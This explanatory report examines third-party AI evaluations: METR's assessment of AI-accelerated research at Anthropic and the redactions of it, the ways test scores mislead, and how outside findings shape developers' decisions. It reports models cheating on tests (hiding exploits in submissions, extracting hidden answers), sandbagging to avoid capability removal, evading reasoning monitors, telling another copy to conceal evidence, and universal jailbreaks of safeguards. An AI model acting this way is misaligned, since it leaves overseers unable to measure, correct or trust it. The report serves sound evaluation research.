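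The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of analysis method. Across the alternative methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The first explanation weakens the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but the second has little effect on it.

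The AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that this could make the acceleration look greater than it is. METR also considered whether Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make twice that rate less impressive. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

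The practical meaning of a gain on the index is also hard to determine. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's gain over Opus 4.6 into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours, which could neither confirm nor refute the conversion. A doubling in the index's growth rate is evidence of faster progress on benchmarks, but it does not show that useful work is growing twice as fast.

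### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason Anthropic's models were improving faster, although the company was using more computing power. More compute would have been the most obvious explanation, since larger training runs have long produced better models.

According to 80,000 Hours, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it continued. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so AI may not have started it.

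An argument by elimination that AI has sped up research can fail if it overlooks another explanation for faster progress. One such explanation is a new way of building models, which can evidently accelerate progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at models from across the industry and found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be driving the change. They brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

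Reasoning models alone probably don't explain what happened at Anthropic, because they were already in use before October 2025 and their effect should appear in the earlier period that METR used for comparison. A later improvement in how Anthropic trains them could still be part of the explanation. METR may have examined this, but readers can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

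### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

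There was a similar argument earlier in the year, when Anthropic employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research examined the claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On a straightforward reading, it means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

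Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but the company's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because the count measures quantity rather than quality.

Simple arithmetic shows how staff could be right about their own work while the company as a whole only doubles its pace. Suppose that half of the time a research project takes goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and that the other half, such as waiting for experiments, stays the same. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 50 days for the unchanged half and a little over 4 days for the rest. The total is about 54 days, so the project runs about 1.85 times as fast. In general:

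overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. With f at 0.5 and s at 12, the overall speedup is 1.85 times. These inputs are hypothetical, and METR did not measure f.

The overall speed-up depends heavily on f. If AI makes the affected work 12 times as fast, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up corresponds to an f between about 25% and 73%. Changes in s can matter much less. If AI affects half the work, doubling s from 6 to 12 raises the overall speed-up only from 1.71 to 1.85. A poll in which staff report twice the benefit they had a few months ago may therefore be weak evidence that the company has sped up.

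A discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* on LessWrong, an online forum, made the same point about bottlenecks. If AI quadruples capacity only at the tightest bottleneck, work speeds up only until the next tightest one limits it. Many or even most employees could work more than four times as fast without the organisation moving much faster.

The arithmetic shows that a twofold acceleration is compatible with the 12-fold figure, but not that the figure is accurate. Staff may be overestimating the benefit, as METR's experience with developers suggests.

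### Whether progress will speed up again

The same formula helps explain why METR looked for bottlenecks. If half of the work stays at its old speed, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall pace. To exceed that limit, AI has to speed up some of the remaining half. For example, if it made 80% of the work 12 times as fast, research would run 3.75 times as fast.

METR considered the supply of new algorithms and data, and the computing power available for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. It therefore inferred a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR wrote that it was not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot examine this important and uncertain part of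 the assessment.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although there were signs that this would change soon. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal automation data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

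Both forecasts assume that AI will automate the remaining work as quickly as it has automated the rest. The two NeurIPS experiments by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because the agents did all the engineering but then failed on judgement. METR saw no bottleneck, which is a reason to take the forecasts seriously but does little to support a particular date.

### What Anthropic removed

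METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also redacted the detailed description of METR's access, so only a summary is public.

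Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing its main conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it did so at the top of the published version. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some entries are vague because a clear description would have revealed sensitive information.

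This lets readers see where the gaps are, but it doesn't help them check the conclusions. METR acknowledged that the published version is not transparent about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Access to the evidence might not settle the matter either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

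Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative than what remains. But informative evidence can also lower an estimate or widen its range, and METR has not claimed that all the redacted evidence supported faster progress. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone outside Anthropic and METR read the full version.

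Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive and that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

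The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, because a detailed account of which research methods benefit most from AI would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for which reason. A second reviewer with no commercial interest in the outcome could check that without publishing anything.

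### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when AI compresses two years of progress into one. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in its models.

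*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

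METR reviewed this part of the August report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its own assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's criticism that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

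Anthropic deserves some credit for writing these reports. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of them, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than the private estimate suggested.

Anthropic published another estimate in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. Because this is a minimum, it is compatible with both the private August estimate and METR's later figure, but readers can learn little from it about whether the company has reached a speed-up of two.

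METR also evaluated Opus 5.5 itself, in partnership with Anthropic. The evaluation is dated 22 September, when METR's other staff were about halfway through their work on the company's data. METR describes such evaluations as a way to understand a model's autonomous capabilities and to try out arrangements for outside testing. Testing a single model such as Opus 5.5 can help establish which research tasks it could take over, but it can't show how much faster the company's research is moving.

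After METR's November assessment, Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but described the project as her colleagues'. The estimate of about two makes her interpretation a natural one.

But METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025, while Anthropic's August statement compares the current pace with what it would be without AI. If, for example, the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without that contribution. The extra help from AI therefore makes it 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast, which is less than double. However, AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, so its full contribution must be greater than this calculation suggests.

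Cotra's reading is plausible, but METR's estimates are too uncertain to establish it. If the current pace were 3 times the baseline and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the same calculation would give 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. At 1.3 times the baseline, it would give about 1.2. The baseline is also debatable, since Anthropic's February wording used 2018 to 2024 as its standard, while METR's comparison starts in March 2024.

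However, the threshold is meant to give early warning, which favours caution. 80,000 Hours notes that by the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Waiting until nobody can dispute that progress has doubled could leave too little time to put these measures in place.

In his response, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", and pointed out that METR did not think AI could yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what further security measures it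 was taking.

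## When can a test result be trusted?

A test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations lists the usual causes. Evaluators have some way to check for each, though some checks are much better than others.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How evaluators check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor harness: the model lacks tools or memory it needs | Too low | Try several harnesses |
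| Small budget: the attempt stops before the model has finished | Too low | Raise the budget until success stops rising |
| Refusals: the model declines the task | Too low | Count the refusals, or test a version without safeguards |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Read its reasoning, give it a motive to underperform, or retrain it on correct answers |
| Broken tasks: good work cannot pass | Usually too low | Review failed attempts by hand |
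| Reward hacking: the model exploits the test | Too high | Search the runs automatically, then review suspicious ones by hand |
| Contamination: the model has seen the answer or can look it up | Too high | Use private or new tasks, and check whether the model already knows their details |

The problems that matter most in a test depend on its conclusion. If an evaluator reports that a model can break into a network, the main concern is whether the model cheated. Cheating is less of a worry if the evaluator reports that a model cannot automate AI research, because it would only have made the model look more capable. That conclusion could be wrong if the harness was weak or the model deliberately underperformed.

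### How METR looks for cheating

When METR measures a time horizon, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people review the flagged runs before METR finalises the scores.

In its November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. It flagged 27 runs, and staff decided that 14 of these were real cheating. METR marked those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures, which lowered the estimated horizon by more than a quarter.

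The correction was larger for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the model's raw results implied a horizon of about 13 hours, but METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

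Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplied the estimate by about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 2 for GPT-5.4, and more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) under its standard method, which counts cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

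When a model cheats on a task, marking the run as a failure understates its ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and marking the run as a success overstates its ability if it could not. If METR caught all the cheating, the model's honest performance on these tasks probably lies between the two resulting estimates, but a range from 11 to 270 hours is too wide to be very useful.

Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. Without long tasks that the model sometimes fails, METR's fitted curve falls to 50% success at a task length beyond the range of the data.

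To see how much this matters, suppose the longest remaining tasks take eight hours and the model succeeds at 85% of them. The horizon, in hours, is then:

h = 8 × (0.85 / 0.15)^(1/b)

Here b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 1.2, the horizon is 34 hours, and if b is 0.6, it is 144 hours. Results on shorter tasks do little to distinguish these values, because the two curves predict success rates of about 99% and 95% on a one-hour task. If the success rate on eight-hour tasks were 95% and b were 0.4, the horizon would be about 12,600 hours.

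These inputs are hypothetical, but they show how the upper end of an interval can reach 11,400 hours even if nobody believes the model can do five years of work. METR calculates its intervals partly by resampling the tasks. Some samples contain hardly any failures on long tasks, which makes the fitted horizon extremely long. The lower end is steadier because the model's many successes on shorter tasks rule out a very short horizon.

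### Was GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical?

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which requires full automation of AI research or a fivefold increase in its pace, sustained for months. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

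Seven months earlier, METR's low-risk conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had depended on OpenAI's models staying below a time horizon of 20 hours until April 2026. METR could not simply repeat that argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the interval for its time horizon reached 40 hours even with all detected cheating counted as failure.

The trend is the weaker of METR's two reasons. In 2025 METR measured a model to find out whether it was on trend. In June 2026 the measurement had failed, so METR used the trend to estimate the result. This estimate is sensible for most new models, but it cannot reveal a model that breaks the trend, and finding such models is one of the main purposes of the test.

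The trend may also have been changing, since METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Anthropic is a different company, and growth on its capability index does not translate directly into time horizons, but small changes in a trend add up quickly. Over eight months, a time horizon grows fourfold if it doubles every four months and sixteenfold if it doubles every two.

OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores for its own model, and METR did not name the benchmarks. However, OpenAI would have had to report scores that were too low to make GPT-5.6 Sol look safely below Critical, and high scores generally win it customers. A weakness shared by all the scores is more likely than deliberately low scores. METR would have been misled if the model had underperformed on every benchmark, but its conclusion would be safer if the model had cheated on them too, because the model's real ability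 would then be lower than its scores.

Later evidence supports METR. Kirgis and colleagues, working independently of OpenAI, found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same errors of judgement as Claude Opus 4.8 on an open-ended research question. In November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure had risen from 13% to 35%. By that estimate the agents still failed at most of these longer tasks, so OpenAI had not automated its research.

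METR was therefore very probably right, but mostly because the Critical level is so demanding. OpenAI's High level is much closer to what current models can do. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first released model to reach High for self-improvement, according to the company's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The evidence METR had in June would have been a poor basis for deciding whether a model had reached High.

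### Harness and budget

The software around a model, called a harness, can change its score more than a new generation of the model does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one class of memory flaws on the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new harness from the research effort Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

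A more recent case is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the model scored 99.9% with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. The neutral-harness score is better for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions, while the specialised-harness score is better evidence of what Astra can do with a harness that suits it.

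OpenAI makes the same distinction in its playbook. It recommends that comparisons use the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. It recommends testing claims about capability with the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably build. Safety decisions usually require the second kind of test, because an attacker can build a better harness too.

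OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding harness. This is a reasonable minimum, but the developer's harness isn't always the best. In 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough. METR suspected Codex was designed for a different kind of work.

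The token budget can affect a result as much as the harness does. AISI tested seven models on two of its cyber ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get the improvement. No model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed to finish it in a test capped at 10 million.

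A cap on tokens distorts results most on long tasks, which are also the tasks that matter most for estimating a strong model's time horizon. The Decoder reported AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. In separate work with Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only with larger token budgets, and that newer models benefited more from the extra tokens. A low cap can therefore hide progress between model generations.

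Evaluators can test whether the token budget is limiting a model's performance by raising it until further increases stop helping. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, which is good evidence that the budget was not limiting the model. AISI had not reached such a plateau on its cyber ranges at 100 million tokens.

### Broken tasks, refusals and contamination

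Broken tasks are easier to deal with, although removing the ones found by the usual check tends to raise the score. METR finds many of them by reading failed runs, which reveals tasks that wrongly reject good work but misses those that wrongly accept bad work. METR acknowledged this bias when it dropped seven tasks from its analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When it enlarged its suite in January 2026, METR (2026) also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

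OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many attempts were affected by refusals. METR keeps many of its tasks private to limit contamination, and when it tests open models, it looks for a hosting company that will not retain the data. Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from finding an answer online during the test, so evaluators also have to check how it used any internet access.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

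Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that hides an ability well looks like a model that lacks it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal.

Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a similar motive in 2026. The model learned that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. It still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another, so its behaviour showed little sign of sandbagging. But according to OpenAI, Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the motive and 0% of those without it.

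A model may perform honestly because it recognises a test for sandbagging, and behave differently when it thinks the stakes are real. The result is still more reassuring than it seems from the 52%. Even if every wrong answer in the 99.6% test came from a sample without signs of recognition, GPT-5.5 would have answered more than 99% of these samples correctly. However, it may have recognised the test in some of these samples without writing so.

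That worry grew with the next model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have learned not to mention them, as OpenAI cautioned in its system card. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that, overall, there was no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Forkast, a weaker source, adds that in one sandbagging test the model was wrong about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples. If so, the model often tried to game the test based on a mistaken idea of what it measured.

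METR also looks for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. It examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using a monitor on some and reading others directly. The monitor flagged seven runs, and all seven were false alarms. It had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and METR admitted that it might not find direct evidence even if the model were sandbagging. The method also depends on the model writing down what it is doing. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its reasoning, according to the OpenAI card that Mowshowitz quotes.

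In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well testers can detect sandbagging. One team trained several models, some of which secretly underperformed, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Signals from inside the models were more useful than their answers, but harmless quirks that the first team had trained into some models set off false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that detectors based on internal signals perform inconsistently across models and poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

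Retraining worked better, restoring a sandbagging model's full performance when the testers trained it on a correct demonstration of the task. Retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This uncertainty hardly matters for a safety decision, since the evaluator mainly wants to know the model's full ability. But the evaluator needs permission to retrain the model and a correct demonstration to train it on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply one for an attack that humans have not yet discovered. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model deliberately trained to underperform may be easier to fix than one that sandbags without having been trained to.

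A disappointing score can have causes other than sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. He may be right, but OpenAI and Sequitur used different tests, which can easily rank the same models differently. Irregular also found no improvement in hacking, although GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range in far less time than GPT-6 Astra. Some of Irregular's exercises may have become too easy, which would be a simpler explanation than sandbagging.

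METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report the model's cheating and concealment, OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. This is only modest reassurance, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour OpenAI missed. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model was already telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

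### What a lower bound means

If a model completes a task, the evaluator has shown that at least one combination of harness, budget and instructions is enough. To show that the model cannot do the task, the evaluator would have to rule out every combination that someone might later try. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound.

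A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, and this evidence is stronger if the test was more likely to reveal the ability. For example, an evaluator might initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the test would reveal it 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 37.5%. A genuine success raises the probability to 100% in both cases.

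Reward hacking makes a success weaker evidence of ability. If a model without the ability could pass 20% of the time by cheating, a pass on the better of the two tests would raise the probability that a model has the ability, but only to about 82%. METR therefore needs to review successes as carefully as failures.

An evaluator who calls a result a lower bound is claiming that the model can do at least this much without cheating, using the harness and budget described. The evaluator cannot then use the same result as an upper bound. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the closest figure to a cautious lower bound is five hours, the bottom of METR's interval when cheating counts as failure. This would support a claim that the model can do substantial software tasks, but it doesn't show whether the model is too weak to be dangerous.

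When Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range in April 2026, AISI wrote that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer checkpoint finished the range a month later. This doesn't prove that the April version could have done so, but it shows that the April result was not an upper limit for later checkpoints of the model.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can do more about misuse by people than about a model acting on its own, because for misuse they need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and plenty of computing power may draw out more than a criminal group could, though perhaps not more than a government. This advantage mostly disappears once a model's weights are public, because attackers can then retrain it themselves. When a model acts on its own,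 even a very skilled evaluator may not be enough, because the model might use abilities that no human tester drew out.

Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but requiring proof is too strict a standard for decisions. If a model fails at much easier tasks, even with several good harnesses and a budget large enough that its scores have stopped rising, it probably can't do far harder ones. This inference gets weaker as a model approaches a capability threshold, and recent models are getting close to several thresholds.

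### What an evaluator should report

OpenAI recommends that reports on tests of advanced AI agents cover these points, subject to security and confidentiality:

- The claim: whether the test compares models, estimates the most a model can do or examines safeguards.
- The tasks, in enough detail for readers to know which skills they test.
- The system: the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
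- The budget in tokens, turns, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of each success where relevant.
- How the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, and how closely the test resembles the broader claim.
- How the evaluator looked for reward hacking, evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the result.

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the evaluator to report it as performance at that budget. If the evaluator has also pushed elicitation as far as feasible, OpenAI wants the result called a lower-bound estimate. It regards under-elicitation that the evaluator could have avoided as a measurement failure. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards.

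These are good recommendations, and several work against OpenAI's interest in having its models appear safe. But OpenAI is the company under test, and it does not ask evaluators to say what information the developer withheld, which evidence the developer supplied, or whether the developer could block publication. OpenAI also warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. That is true, but a developer could make the same argument against any test its safeguards fail.

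METR's reporting fills part of this gap. Its GPT-5.6 Sol report opens with a note that OpenAI had to approve publication, and METR was equally open about Anthropic's redactions in its later study of the company.

METR's June report does less well on some of OpenAI's points. It defines cheating, gives examples and explains how the result changes under each way of treating it, which is the most important thing for a reader to know. But it does not give the token budget or the number of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, both of which METR had published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also does not name the benchmarks whose scores OpenAI supplied, so outsiders cannot check one of the two reasons METR gave for placing the model below Critical.

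## How do outside findings enter a developer's decisions?

An outside evaluator gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers these findings alongside the company's own test results. It recommends how to classify a model and advises whether its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders then decide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The public gets a summary of that report, without the details that might help an attacker.

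The evaluator has no vote, and outsiders can't see how much weight the committee gave the evaluator's findings. Some findings reach the public mainly as a few paragraphs in the system card, which the developer writes. For example, when OpenAI summarised METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it added its own fairly benign explanation of the model's cheating. It suggested that training for persistence and better instruction-following may have led the model to go beyond the limits of the test.

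OpenAI can also classify a model without any outside test. In September 2026, it used its own automated evaluations to place two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at High for hacking but below Critical. This was a fairly safe judgement, because GPT-6 Sol built working exploits for a set of recently disclosed browser flaws at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Outside work is optional under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask for it if it wants more evidence. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that independent tests "supplement" the ones it runs under the framework.

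Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic used in 2025, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic committed to consulting outside experts on its assessments, but did not commit to following their advice. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has explained its reasoning in Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed the parts on automated research. METR published its reviews in May and November, each about three months after the report it covered. Its objections to the evidence in the February report led only to small corrections.

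Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. It lets the company bring in outside evaluators when their expertise would help show how close a model is to a threshold. Outside evaluators cannot block a release at any of the three companies.

An outside finding that comes before a developer's decision did not necessarily influence it. The evidence of influence is strong if the developer changed the specific thing the evaluator had criticised and credits the evaluator, but weak if the developer's own tests had already given it the same reason to act.

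### The gpt-oss review

Outside reviewers can change how a developer tests a model. Before releasing the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, for example, OpenAI changed its retraining experiment in response to reviewers who had pointed out "decision-relevant gaps".

The review came at the right time, before the model's release, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. There is also strong evidence that the review had an effect, since OpenAI itself credits the reviewers with changes to the experiment. But OpenAI doesn't claim that they changed its view of the risk or its decision to release the model.

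The recommendations that OpenAI declined are harder to judge. A reviewer's recommendation can be impractical or mistaken, and published reasons let other experts assess the developer's answer. Still, OpenAI decided which criticisms of its own experiment to accept. It had also defined the reviewers' role, explaining that it was more productive to have them concentrate on "confirmation of the claims".

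### Jailbreaks that OpenAI fixed

Outsiders have repeatedly prompted OpenAI to change its safeguards. In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. This finding clearly caused OpenAI to change them, because OpenAI was responding to a specific attack that AISI had shown it. However, AISI could not verify the fix.

This kind of cooperation had begun by July 2025, when OpenAI worked with CAISI, the American institute, to explore how outsiders could help it find and fix security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

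OpenAI gave AISI much more access for GPT-5.6. AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for misuse, the exact wording of the policy that model applies, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave GPT-5.6's hacking ability intact.

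OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, then released the model on 9 July. AISI expected that further testing would find similar jailbreaks.

That expectation is more important than any single jailbreak. AISI was in effect telling OpenAI that the safeguards had a general weakness, which blocking the reported attacks wouldn't fix. The finding also bears on OpenAI's reasoning about risk. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and having to find a new trick for each exchange would soon make the attack impractical. With AISI's jailbreaks, an attacker wouldn't have to do that.

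OpenAI had reasonable replies. Real attackers would see less of the safeguards than AISI did, so they would probably need longer. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and can ban them, which a test of the model's answers doesn't measure. Four private red-teaming organisations had tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI had addressed all their findings before launch. OpenAI's own automated search for attacks had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark at first and on none after further fixes.

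OpenAI changed GPT-5.6's safeguards in response to AISI's findings, but there is no visible sign that the findings delayed the release. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable despite AISI's forecast that more jailbreaks existed.

### How outsiders supported GPT-5.6's classification

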